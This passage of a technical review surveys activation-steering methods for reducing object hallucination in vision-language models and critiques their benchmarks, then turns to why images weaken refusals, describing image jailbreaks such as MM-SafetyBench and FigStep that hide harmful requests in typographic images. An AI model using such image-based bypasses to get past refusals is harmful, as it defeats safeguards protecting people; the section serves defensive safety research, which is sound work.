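| Qwen-VL | MESA | 29.0 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5, early stopping could explain much of VTI's effect. Captions became 19% shorter and lost 2.6 points of recall, while the share of false objects (CHAIR-I) hardly fell. On Qwen-VL, captions became 15% shorter, but recall barely changed and CHAIR-I fell by a third. A model that only stopped early would probably have missed more real objects. The direct test would cut off the unsteered model's captions at the same length, much as Lee did for preference-trained models, but the researchers didn't run it.

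### Removing directions from the weights

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from caption pairs like VTI's but removes directions instead of adding them. Each pair has an accurate caption of an image and a hallucinated version in which GPT-3.5 has replaced real objects with plausible false ones. At each decoder layer, *Nullu* averages the activations over all tokens and subtracts the accurate caption's average from the hallucinated one's. It then uses singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the few directions that account for most of these differences.

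If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the edit to the layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately) is

$$W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,W$$

This uses projection to remove the part of the network's output that lies along those directions. The change is built into the weights, so it adds no computation at run time. It is less thorough than projecting the activation itself, because attention and earlier layers can still contribute values along the removed directions.

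Yang and colleagues removed four directions from each of layers 16 to 32. On LLaVA-1.5, with captions capped at 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 20.4% to 15.2% and CHAIR-I from 7.1% to 5.3%. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference captions, stayed at 15.7.

When they removed only the top two directions, however, CHAIR-S was 20.2%, almost the same as with no edit. The two largest differences between accurate and hallucinated captions therefore seem to have little to do with hallucination, at least on this test. Methods that keep only the first principal component may have the same problem. But Yang and colleagues average over all tokens, while VTI uses the last one, so the components may not match.

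Yang and colleagues passed the directions through the model's output layer, which converts activations into word scores. They found common words such as "background" and "middle", which LLaVA-1.5 also used often when describing distorted images. They infer that the directions carry a language prior, meaning what the decoder tends to write regardless of the image. The method is meant to suppress this prior, but the decoder also relies on it to write normal English.

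Unlike VTI, Nullu doesn't shorten captions. The entanglement study found that captions stayed about the same length or grew slightly, but that the edited model used common words less often and rare words more often. The study raises the concern that this makes descriptions too specific. In one of its examples, the edited model states an exact but wrong time for a clock.

The change in word frequencies shows that the edit affects more than hallucination, but there is little evidence that it makes the captions worse. Hallucinated objects tend to be common ones, so a model that stops inventing them should use some common words less. GPT-4V also rated Nullu's answers on LLaVA-Bench as more accurate (up from 5.89 to 6.53 out of 10) and more detailed (up from 5.02 to 5.59), although that benchmark has only 24 images.

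### Training a cleaner direction

The entanglement study attributes the entanglement to random perturbations. Noise and masks change many things about how a model processes an image, so the resulting difference in activations reflects more than hallucination. Perturbations can't fully explain the entanglement, though, because VTI's textual vectors and Nullu's directions both come from pairs of captions for an intact image.

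The proposed remedy, MESA, replaces the random perturbation with a trained one. The researchers first run the VLM on degraded versions of each image (noisy, masked, blurred, cut up and shuffled, or missing altogether) and record the scores for the first token of the answer. They then train a small two-layer network to make a limited change to the image tokens, while the VLM's own weights stay fixed. The training objective is

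$$L = \sum_k w_k\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{changed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{degraded},k}) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{changed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{original}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of word probabilities is from another, and $w_k$ gives more weight to degradations that change the answer more. The first term covers the 50 most likely tokens and pulls the model towards what it would write given a degraded image. The second leaves out the few most likely tokens and keeps the rest close to their original probabilities, on the assumption that hallucination mostly reorders the top few candidates.

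Finally, the researchers subtract the changed activations from the original ones and take the first principal component of the differences at each layer. At run time, they add this component only to the activations of generated tokens.

MESA had the lowest hallucination rates in the table above, with modest side effects. LLaVA-1.5 lost 1.9 points of recall, and Qwen-VL lost none. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered 50.9% of the annotated content without steering, 50.4% with MESA, 48.2% with Nullu and 47.6% with VTI.

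The two training terms work much better together than alone, but apparently not for the stated reason. The second term is supposed to protect the model's normal writing, but when the researchers trained with it alone, average caption length fell from 98.7 to 93.8 and recall from 77.7% to 75.6%. With only the first term, average length rose to 104.4 and recall to 79.3%, but CHAIR-S improved by just 2.4 points. The second term, not the first, therefore seems to shorten the captions.

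MESA also doesn't fully separate hallucination from other properties of the captions. Recall dropped significantly at a steering strength of 1.6, just above the 1.4 used for captions. When the model sampled its words instead of always taking the most likely one, MESA shortened captions by 8 to 11 and lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the sampling method.

### Subtracting the language prior

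REVIS, the method of Wu and colleagues, avoids differences between captions by using the same caption twice, once with the image and once without:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \text{mean}\big(h(\text{image, accurate caption}) - h(\text{no image, accurate caption})\big)$$

Length and style can't differ within such a pair, so this vector should represent what the image contributes. At strengths below 0.4 it worked better than VTI on Qwen2.5-VL. Above 0.5 performance worsened rapidly, and at about 0.7 the model produced empty or endlessly repeated text. CHAIR then fell to zero, its best possible score, because the model no longer described anything.

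Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to entanglement with the language prior, for which they compute a second direction:

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \text{mean}\big(h(\text{no image, hallucinated caption}) - h(\text{no image, refusal})\big)$$

The refusals are short statements that there is no image to describe. In deep layers the raw vector and the prior direction are similar, so adding more of the raw vector also adds more of the tendency to guess. Their remedy is to subtract the shared component:

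$$v_{\text{vis}} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\|v_{\text{prior}}\|^2}\, v_{\text{prior}}$$

If the raw vector is (3,4) and the prior direction is (0,1), their dot product is 4, so the method subtracts 4 × (0,1) and leaves (3,0). Steering along (3,0) no longer moves the activation in the prior direction.

The vector has also shrunk from length 5 to length 3. Unless the experimenter rescales it, the same strength now gives a weaker push, which could make the purified vector look more stable than it is. The size of this effect depends on how similar the two directions are. Wu and colleagues call the similarity high but give no number. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured a cosine of 0.40 between similarly constructed directions in LLaVA-1.5. At that value,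 the projection shortens the vector by only 8% and turns it by about 24 degrees, which is a fairly small change to credit with preventing collapse.

The prior direction is itself entangled, because a hallucinated caption differs from a one-sentence refusal in length, style and subject as well as guesswork. Subtracting this direction may therefore protect caption length partly by accident.

REVIS also steers more sparsely than VTI, which changes every layer at every step. REVIS changes one deep layer, and only when the current activation points too far from the visual direction. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for this using activations from correct answers, so that REVIS would leave about 80% of them uncorrected.

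The tests of general ability were MME, which has yes/no questions on perception and reasoning, and MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions that require skills such as reading text and arithmetic.

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.0 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 8.2 | 2,328 → 2,345 | 70.2 → 72.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.0 → 26.0 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 1,804 → 1,817 | 47.0 → 47.5 |
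| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.0 → 30.0 | 15.8 → 14.2 | 1,754 → 1,787 | 35.9 → 33.5 |

VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4 in the same experiments, so REVIS does far less damage. But REVIS still lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by 2.4 points, although Wu and colleagues call that score stable. LLaVA-1.5's recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1, while its spatial awareness improved. The CHAIR results come from only 100 images, so the drop on Qwen2.5-VL is a difference of six captions. Gains on newer models vary, with CHAIR-S falling from 30% to 23% on InternVL3.5 but only from 45% to 43% on Qwen3-VL.

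The projection doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 with the purified vector at every step, the model still collapsed, in one example repeating "until" hundreds of times. Qwen2.5-VL did equally well with and without the threshold. The choice of layer mattered for both models. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering any of the four layers before the chosen one lowered the MM-Vet score below that of the unsteered model, to as low as 60.4.

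### Shorter captions and fewer errors

With REVIS, fewer of Qwen2.5-VL's captions had a false object, but the share of false objects among all those mentioned didn't fall. One explanation is that the model named fewer objects. If each object has an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with five objects has a 41% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.9^5$). With three objects the chance is 27%, even though each object is just as likely to be false. Wu and colleagues report neither caption length nor recall, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

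Alvi and colleagues do give caption lengths for LLaVA-1.5, from tests of EGDR, a variant of REVIS. With VTI, captions shrank from 96 words to 78, and CHAIR-S fell from 53% to 36%. This drop is larger than the simple calculation would predict from an 18% cut in objects, so the remaining errors may also have been concentrated in fewer captions. CHAIR-I went from 15.3% to 15.6%, so an object that the steered model named was no more likely to be real. Their version of REVIS's fixed threshold gave captions of 88 words and a CHAIR-I of 14.3%, which suggests that REVIS also shortens captions, though by less.

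This is not an independent replication, because several of their LLaVA-NeXT scores match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal place, even though the two papers describe different image samples.

Three kinds of measurement help to separate better grounding from saying less, and each paper made only some of them:

| Method | Objects covered by captions | Control for length | Tasks other than captioning |
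|---|---|---|---|
| Nullu | offline version of POPE | 64-token cap | MME |
| MESA | recall, AMBER coverage | average length only | POPE, AMBER questions |
| REVIS | none | caps of 64, 128 and 512 tokens | POPE, MME, MM-Vet, MMMU-Pro |
| EGDR | none | average length, same three caps | POPE, MME, MM-Vet |

Nullu's offline POPE checks whether the objects in the POPE questions appear in the model's captions. Its accuracy and precision imply that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned about 64% of the objects that were in the images before the edit and 63% after it, while precision rose from 92.0% to 93.5%. This is good evidence that Nullu doesn't work by leaving objects out.

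Token caps don't fully control for length. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) used caps of 64 and 512 tokens to offset the advantage that short answers have on CHAIR. A tight cap works well if both versions of the model would otherwise write more, but it doesn't lengthen short captions. Under the 64-token cap, REVIS halved Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR-S from 14% to 7% and cut CHAIR-I from 6.4% to 3.4%, which is better evidence of grounding than the result at 512 tokens. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, however, the altered model wrote 28 words under a 64-token cap while the original wrote nearly 50. The researchers name a comparison at fully matched length, with human ratings of quality, as their most important missing control.

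Another option is to count false objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5 produces about 1.1. This measure still favours short captions. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that false objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption, so cutting a caption in half would lower the rate without any change in the model. Comparing steered captions with unsteered ones cut to the same length avoids this problem.

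On yes/no questions, a model can't avoid hallucinating by writing a shorter caption, but it can by becoming less willing to say yes. On POPE's popular COCO split in the entanglement study, VTI reduced the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed from 24% to 6%, but it also reduced the share of present objects confirmed from 90% to 78%. With MESA, the figures were 10% and 85%. On the adversarial split, REVIS instead made Qwen2.5-VL confirm more of both the present objects (80% to 86%) and the absent ones (6% to 11%). This is evidence against a general reluctance to name things, but the model also hallucinated more on those questions.

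A fair reply to the complaint about length is that a shorter caption can be better, for example when the unsteered one ends with a sentence about a bottle that isn't there. Requiring equal length would penalise the model for deleting that sentence, or reward it for replacing the sentence with padding. Recall is a fairer test because it falls only when the caption drops real objects. With VTI, Qwen-VL's captions became 15% shorter and lost almost no recall, which supports this reply. The reply is weaker for LLaVA-1.5, whose captions also lost some real objects.

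The end-of-answer scores also count against this defence of VTI. If steering removed only false statements, the margin should fall mainly where the next sentence would have been false. VTI lowered it throughout the caption, which looks more like a general push to stop that removes many errors because errors come late. Recall alone can't settle the question either, because CHAIR counts only 80 kinds of object, so a caption can lose every correct colour, position and action without lowering recall.

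## Fixed vectors and vectors chosen for each input

VTI, Nullu and MESA each make the same change to the model whatever the image and question. This takes little computation, but different inputs can need opposite corrections. Suppose a model wrongly says there is no dog in one photograph and wrongly says there is a chair in another. A push towards "yes" fixes the first answer but makes the second error more likely. A fixed vector can help with both only if it represents something more general, such as reliance on the image. Researchers disagree about whether such a general direction is good enough or each input needs its own correction.

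A correction can depend on the input in its direction, its strength or its place (the layer, the part of the layer and the token). In symbols, for an input $x$,

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha_{\ell,t}(x)\, v_\ell(x)$$

VTI uses the same $\alpha$ and $v$ for every input $x$. The choice of strength can also determine where steering applies, because setting the strength to zero at a token leaves that token unsteered. REVIS varies the strength crudely, by switching its correction on and off.

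### Predicting a direction for each input

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, presented L2S, which predicts a new direction for every input. Training starts with a contrast pair made for that particular input. For a POPE question, the researchers force LLaVA-1.5 to begin its answer with the correct word and let it finish the sentence, then do the same with the wrong word. If the image shows a skier and the question is about a couch, one completion denies that there is a couch and the other describes a couch in the snow. The target vector is the difference between the activations at layer 14, averaged over the tokens of each completion:

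$$z_x = h(x, \text{right answer}) - h(x, \text{wrong answer})$$

Adding $z_x$ improves the answers, but it requires already knowing the right answer. L2S therefore trains a small network $g$ to predict $z_x$ from $h_x$, the activation of the last prompt token. Training mainly minimises the squared error $\|z_x - g(h_x)\|^2$. At run time, L2S adds $\alpha\, g(h_x)$ to the activations of the generated tokens.

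The network has two layers of weights with 100 hidden units between them. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 820,000 weights, roughly 0.01% as many as a 7-billion-parameter model has. Its second layer is linear, so every vector it predicts is a combination of the same 100 directions, in proportions that depend on the input. Training took about a minute on one GPU.

These are the accuracies on POPE:

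| Split | No steering | Random vector | Average of the targets | L2S | True target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The average vector made the model slightly worse. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects in the questions, but a simpler explanation is that averaging largely cancels the component that changes the answer. The target vector points from "no" to "yes" when the right answer is "yes" and the other way when it is "no", and POPE has equal numbers of both. For example, (4,1) and (−4,1) average to (0,1). The average is therefore a very weak representative of fixed vectors, since VTI's fixed vectors raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy by almost seven points.

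To predict the target, L2S's network must determine from the model's activation whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". On POPE, L2S is therefore close to a classifier for the presence of objects, trained on 70% of the benchmark's 9,000 labelled questions, with its prediction fed back into the model. That may be useful, since it suggests that the activation contains information the model doesn't use in its answer, but it is not a general correction for hallucination.

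The evaluation also has two problems. Parekh and colleagues don't say whether they split the data by image. Each image has several questions, so splitting by question would put test images into the training set. All but one of the 15 reported F1 scores also equal $2A/(1+A)$ after rounding, where $A$ is the accuracy, and the exception is off by only 0.1 points. The F1 scores therefore give no information about the balance between "yes" and "no" answers.

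The effect on captions was much smaller. Over 500 COCO images, CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 51.8%, a difference of only five captions, and CHAIR-I fell from 17.3% to 16.1% (the paper appears to have swapped the two labels). Recall rose from 71.2% to 73.5% at the same caption length, so the lower CHAIR scores didn't come from captions that described less.

### Refusing or recommending an expert

The safety experiment better illustrates why inputs might need different directions. Parekh and colleagues used 1,531 queries from MM-SafetyBench, a set of image jailbreaks. Each image has the name of an activity printed at the bottom, and a harmless-looking text prompt asks for the steps to carry it out. In nine scenarios the activity is harmful, and the model should decline. In the other three (law, finance and health), the researchers wanted the model to recommend a professional. They wrote separate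 contrast pairs for harmful activities, legal or financial advice, and health advice, and kept a fifth of the queries for testing.

A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The unsafe score below is the share of answers whose probability exceeded a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. Answers counted as recommending an expert if they matched a list of phrases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer's quality from 0 to 9.

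| Steering | Unsafe score | Recommends an expert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 18.3% | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| Average over all pairs | 16.1% | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| Average, "harmful activity" pair only | 8.9% | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| L2S | 8.2% | 39.5% | 6.56 |

On harmfulness, L2S did no better than a fixed vector from a single pair of prompts (p = 0.75). It did better at recommending experts. The shares reported for expert recommendations all correspond to whole numbers out of 76, so the gap between 27.6% and 39.5% is probably 21 answers against 30, which could be chance. The list of phrases used to detect these recommendations also includes "medical care" and "provide guidance", which can appear in an answer that doesn't recommend an expert.

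A random vector of the same length achieved almost half of L2S's reduction in the unsafe score, but it lowered quality more than L2S did. Some of L2S's apparent safety gain therefore comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

Parekh and colleagues also found that target vectors from the same type of pair were very similar across inputs, while those from different types were not. L2S therefore mainly has to predict which of three vectors an input needs here. Three stored vectors and a simple classifier might have done just as well, but the experiments don't include that comparison. In the printed examples, applying the "harmful activity" vector to every input often made the model treat harmless questions, such as one about financial stability, as dangerous.

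### Choosing from four stored vectors

Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering (DMAS) stores a few vectors and picks one for each input. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these vectors from questions with known answers in two benchmarks, SEED and AMBER. DMAS steers attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer's attention step, each with its own weights over the other tokens.

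The researchers made two comparisons on LLaVA-1.5 to decide which heads to steer. The largest differences between right and wrong answers about the same image were mostly in heads of layer 30, while those between clean and noisy images were in layer 31. They conclude that truthfulness and visual perception mostly engage different heads. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because both layers are at the end of the decoder, where activations tend to be large and any comparison may produce big differences.

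They then grouped the questions into four clusters by meaning and computed a truthfulness vector for each. The clusters' activation differences occupied separate regions of a two-dimensional plot, which the researchers take as a reason to choose a vector by topic. However, some questions are multiple-choice and others yes/no, so the clusters could differ in answer format as much as in topic.

At run time, DMAS works as follows:

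1. A separate sentence encoder converts the user's question into a vector.
2. DMAS compares it with the average question of each cluster and retrieves the truthfulness vector of the closest one.
3. It adds that vector to the heads with the largest truthfulness differences.
4. It adds a visual vector to the heads that differed most between clean and noisy images.

The visual vector is the same for every input. It comes from comparing a clean image paired with a correct list of its objects to a noisy copy paired with a list of wrong objects.

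DMAS selects vectors using only the text of the question, so two different images with the same question get the same vectors. On CHAIR, researchers normally use one prompt for all the images, and DMAS then works as a fixed-vector method. It still lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 30.8%, compared with 35.8% for VTI. That improvement can't come from adapting to the image. Yin and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length, so part of it could come from less detailed captions.

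Selecting a vector for each input has more scope on MME, which asks different types of question. On its questions about existence, count, position and colour, selection raised LLaVA-1.5's total from 565 to 660 out of 800. In an appendix where both versions use the same decoding, the unsteered model scores 605, so a fair estimate of the gain is 55 points rather than 95. Merging all the truthfulness vectors into one helped less than selection, and on Qwen-VL the merged vector scored below the unsteered model on questions about position.

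This is direct evidence for choosing the vector by question type, although a merged vector may need a different strength. The researchers searched ranges for DMAS's two strengths and number of heads that allow 726 combinations, and they don't mention a separate set of questions for choosing among them. When they built the database from POPE alone, which has only one type of question, the MME total was still 630, so almost half of the gain didn't need varied questions.

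Precision and recall on POPE show that DMAS corrected different errors on different image collections. On the adversarial COCO split, DMAS raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed from 73% to 85%, but it also raised the share of absent objects the model confirmed from 15% to 19%. The model also confirmed more absent objects on the other two COCO splits. On the adversarial GQA split, it confirmed more of the present objects (86%, up from 79%) and fewer of the absent ones (23%, down from 29%). DMAS improved newer models modestly, lowering CHAIR-S from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3.

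### Steering only some words

In the sentence "a giraffe is standing next to a tree", a model needs the image for "giraffe" but hardly for "to". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, measured this by comparing the probability of each word in an answer with and without the image:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image, prompt, earlier words}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt, earlier words})$$

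The difference was close to zero for most words, and a small minority accounted for a disproportionate share of the total. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a steering vector averaged over all tokens is mostly noise, because if only a tenth of the tokens shift by $v$, the average shift is $0.1v$ and the other tokens contribute nothing useful. They also conclude that steering every token with the same strength disturbs many words that need no correction.

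Their method, TLVS, keeps one direction per layer but varies the strength from word to word. It finds the direction by subtracting the mean activation of the tokens that depended least on the image from that of the tokens that depended most. This direction also mixes image dependence with other properties, since words like "giraffe" and "to" differ in many ways. An optional step then refines the vectors by gradient descent to make human-corrected answers more likely without changing the model's other word probabilities much.

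At each generation step, TLVS runs the model with and without the image. It measures the distance between the two sets of word probabilities and converts it into a steering strength between a minimum and a maximum, while keeping the steering direction fixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately on LLaVA-1.5. The last two columns, from AMBER, give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination and the share of annotated objects that the descriptions cover.

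| Version | POPE accuracy | Hallucinated descriptions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.1 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| Initial vectors, fixed strength | 86.8 | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| Refined vectors, fixed strength | 88.7 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Refined vectors, varying strength | 89.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 |

The last two rows are the best evidence so far that adapting to the input helps. With the same vectors, varying the strength for each input reduced hallucination further and also recovered the lost coverage. Lowering a fixed strength would normally improve one and worsen the other, unless that strength was far too high. The same happened on Qwen2.5-VL, where hallucinated descriptions fell from 20.0% to 16.7% and coverage rose from 48.9% to 51.2%.

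On POPE, by contrast, the fixed-strength version achieved about three quarters of the gain. That makes sense because only one word matters in a yes/no answer. Varying the strength requires a second pass through the model for every token, which raised the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

### A trained module

SteerVLM leaves the direction, strength and place to a trained module. Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, insert it after the attention step of the decoder's layers. The user describes the wanted behaviour and its converse in two short prompts, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels obligatory". At each layer, the module receives the activations for these two prompts, the current activation, and the activation the model would have had without steering. Two small attention layers turn these into a proposed change $s$. A gate $g$ then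 decides, for each coordinate separately, what fraction of the change to apply:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(g \odot s)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. If the proposed change is (4,−2) and the gate is (0.5,0), the activation moves by (2,0). All layers share one module, which learns how strongly to steer each layer, so nobody has to pick a layer by hand.

The module has 0.14% as many parameters as the VLM. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that would be about 10 million, or twelve times as many as L2S. It also needs far more training than L2S. Sivakumar and colleagues started from 61,391 images and 463 prompts, used a 72-billion-parameter VLM to write the example responses, and trained the module for five passes over the data on eight A100 GPUs.

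The SteerVLM paper reports that its method outperforms earlier steering methods at following such prompts and at reducing hallucination. In the prompt-following tests, the static vectors were computed from 150 image–prompt pairs per topic, while SteerVLM was trained on its whole training set, which did not include the test prompts. This is a fair test of whether the module generalises, but it can't separate the benefit of adapting to each input from the benefit of having a much larger trained component.

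### One vector from one example

OSGA, the method in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026), supports the use of fixed vectors. It optimises a single vector on a single image and reuses it for every input with the same purpose.

Shi and colleagues began by comparing vectors computed separately for each image with a single shared vector. On 500 images, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 53.0%. Computing a vector for each image reduced this to 47.8%, while applying the vector from one random image to all the others gave 51.4% (± 3.1 points). Because the shared vector kept part of the benefit even though it came from an unrelated image, they infer that vectors made for individual inputs contain a component shared by inputs with the same purpose.

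OSGA tries to find this component by training. It has the model caption a set of images repeatedly and picks the image whose captions vary most in their CHAIR scores, on the theory that the model can learn most from images it describes correctly only some of the time. The researchers call this self-supervised because the model writes the captions itself, although CHAIR needs labels for the objects in the images. The chosen image shows giraffes on a hillside. One caption describes two giraffes, and the other adds an ostrich.

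Gradient descent then adjusts the 4,096 numbers of the vector $v$, with the model's weights fixed. Leaving out a penalty term, the objective is

$$L(v) = -\sum_k \log P(y^{+}_k; v) - \sum_k \log\big(1 - P(y^{-}_k; v)\big)$$

Minimising $L$ makes the words of the accurate caption $y^{+}$ more likely and those of the hallucinated caption $y^{-}$ less likely. The penalty keeps $v$ close to a "generative anchor". To make the anchor, the researchers use a text-to-image model to generate an image from the VLM's own caption, then subtract a multiple of that image's features from those of the real image. Anything hallucinated in the caption should appear only in the generated image, so the anchor points away from the hallucinated content. At run time, OSGA adds $v$ to all the image tokens at one layer.

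With this vector, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell to 28.8% and its CHAIR-I fell from 14.0% to 7.7%. Hallucination dropped by much more than the five points that individual vectors had achieved without optimisation. Recall also fell, from 81.0% to 77.3%, so the model omitted more real objects.

The POPE results also contradict the idea that one vector can't handle questions with opposite answers. Shi and colleagues report accuracy and F1, and together these determine recall:

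$$\text{recall} = \frac{F1\,(1-A)}{1-F1}$$

On the adversarial COCO split, this gives a recall of 77% both with and without the fixed vector, so steering did not make the model deny more of the objects that were there. The share of absent objects that the model confirmed fell from 25% to 8%.

The result depends heavily on the example. Ten randomly chosen examples gave an average CHAIR-S of 24.6%, slightly better than the 25.8% for the selected example in the same comparison. But their average recall was only 67.4%, compared with 77.6%, because a badly chosen example mainly makes the model name fewer objects.

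OSGA has other limits. Shi and colleagues warn that optimisation on yes/no tasks can easily produce a vector that makes the model always give the same answer. At strengths above 1, steering layers 10 to 22 increased hallucination, while steering the first five layers reduced it, so users still have to find the right layers. On Qwen2-VL, the average of the two CHAIR scores fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%. Shi and colleagues also needed a second vector for safety, optimised on another example. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at recognising abusive memes from 46% to 56%, though this is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

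### Adaptation or optimisation

| Method | What depends on the input | Data | Training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2S | direction | thousands of questions with answers, or queries sorted by scenario | about a minute on one GPU, after collecting activations | one small network per input |
| DMAS | direction, by question | questions with answers from two benchmarks | none, but a large search over settings | one search per question |
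| TLVS | strength, by token | model answers, plus human corrections | gradient descent on the vectors | twice the time per token |
| SteerVLM | direction, strength and place | responses for tens of thousands of images | eight A100 GPUs | a module in the decoder, plus unsteered activations |
| OSGA | nothing | one caption pair, chosen with object labels | gradient descent on one vector | one addition |

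DMAS needs less data than the table suggests, because a quarter of its questions gave nearly the same results.

The most prominent comparisons in these papers vary two things at once: whether the steering adapts to the input and whether it is trained. Parekh and colleagues compare a trained network that adapts to the input with a plain average that doesn't, and the network reduces hallucination more. Shi and colleagues compare a trained vector that doesn't adapt with untrained vectors that do, and the trained vector is better by 19 points of CHAIR-S. The trained method does better in both comparisons, which suggests that training matters more than adaptation. The number of trained parameters is a poor explanation for the gains, since OSGA has by far the fewest and one of the largest effects.

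Adaptation seems to help in some cases. The DMAS experiment with a merged vector supports choosing the vector by question type when a model has to handle several types, and the TLVS experiment supports varying the steering strength within long descriptions, where most words need no correction. Neither shows that each image needs its own direction. L2S comes closest to testing that claim, but it appears to be choosing between three vectors in the safety tests and acting as a trained classifier on POPE.

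Two experiments that need fairly little compute would settle much of this. The first would optimise a single fixed vector on the same training questions as L2S. The second would give each input the vector that L2S predicted for a different input. This keeps the number of parameters, the training data and the sizes of the vectors the same, and removes only the match between vector and input.

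## How an image weakens a model's refusal

A VLM that answers a harmful request sent with an image will often refuse the same request sent as text alone. Its decoder must therefore still contain whatever produces the refusal, so steering might restore the refusal. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a steering method called ShiftDC. The method is based on the explanation that the image moves the decoder's activation in the direction that leads from harmful text requests to harmless ones.

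Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks that put the harmful part of a request in an image. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) measures how often a model complies in 13 scenarios, from illegal activity to financial advice. Its images are generated pictures of the harmful subject, typographic images of harmful keywords, or a combination of the two. Each question also has a text-only version. *FigStep* (2023) measures whether a model follows harmful instructions written in an image. The instructions are phrases such as "Steps to" or "Methods to" on a white background, which prompt the model to write a list.

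### The argument behind ShiftDC

The argument has four premises:

1. The decoder's activations separate harmful from harmless requests when both arrive as text.
2. Presenting the same content as an image moves the activation. This movement is the modality shift.
3. Part of the shift lies along the text-derived direction from harmful to harmless, and it points towards harmless.
4. That part of the shift causes the failure to refuse.

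Zou and colleagues tested these on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took 160 harmful requests from eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. For each request, they made a text-only counterpart by replacing the image with the model's own caption of it. They then trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to predict from the last token's activation whether a request was harmful.

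The probes reached about 90% accuracy on text in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets, so a probe could partly learn to tell the datasets apart. That might inflate the 90%, but it doesn't easily explain the drop with images.

In a two-dimensional plot of layer 15, the text and image inputs formed separate groups, which supports the second premise. To test the third, Zou and colleagues trained a probe on text and applied it to image inputs. It labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Its errors were therefore mostly harmful image inputs that resembled harmless text.

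A simpler explanation for these results may be that the model doesn't properly detect the harmful content in an image until someone asks it for a caption. The activation would then look harmless because the model hadn't detected the harm, and the image format itself would have no effect.

Blank images help to rule this out, because the harmful content stays in the text. When Zou and colleagues added a blank image to harmful text requests, the activations still moved towards those of harmless requests, and some of the requests succeeded. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, found a much larger effect on VLSafe, a set of harmful text requests paired with harmless images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 1.9% of the requests unsafely without an image, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original image, so most of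 the increase came from adding any image at all.

### Correlation and cause

To test the fourth premise, Zou and colleagues computed the safety direction from text alone:

$$s = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}})$$

The direction $s$ resembles a refusal direction with the sign reversed, except that it separates requests by their content rather than by the model's response. Across several groups of harmful requests, the cosine between $s$ and the average modality shift was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusal and below 0.2 for those that the model refused.

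But Zou and colleagues grouped the requests by whether they succeeded, so the attack success rate is necessarily 100% in one group and 0% in the other. This makes a plot of attack success against cosine look more impressive than it should. The difference in cosine is still informative, but it doesn't show what caused what.

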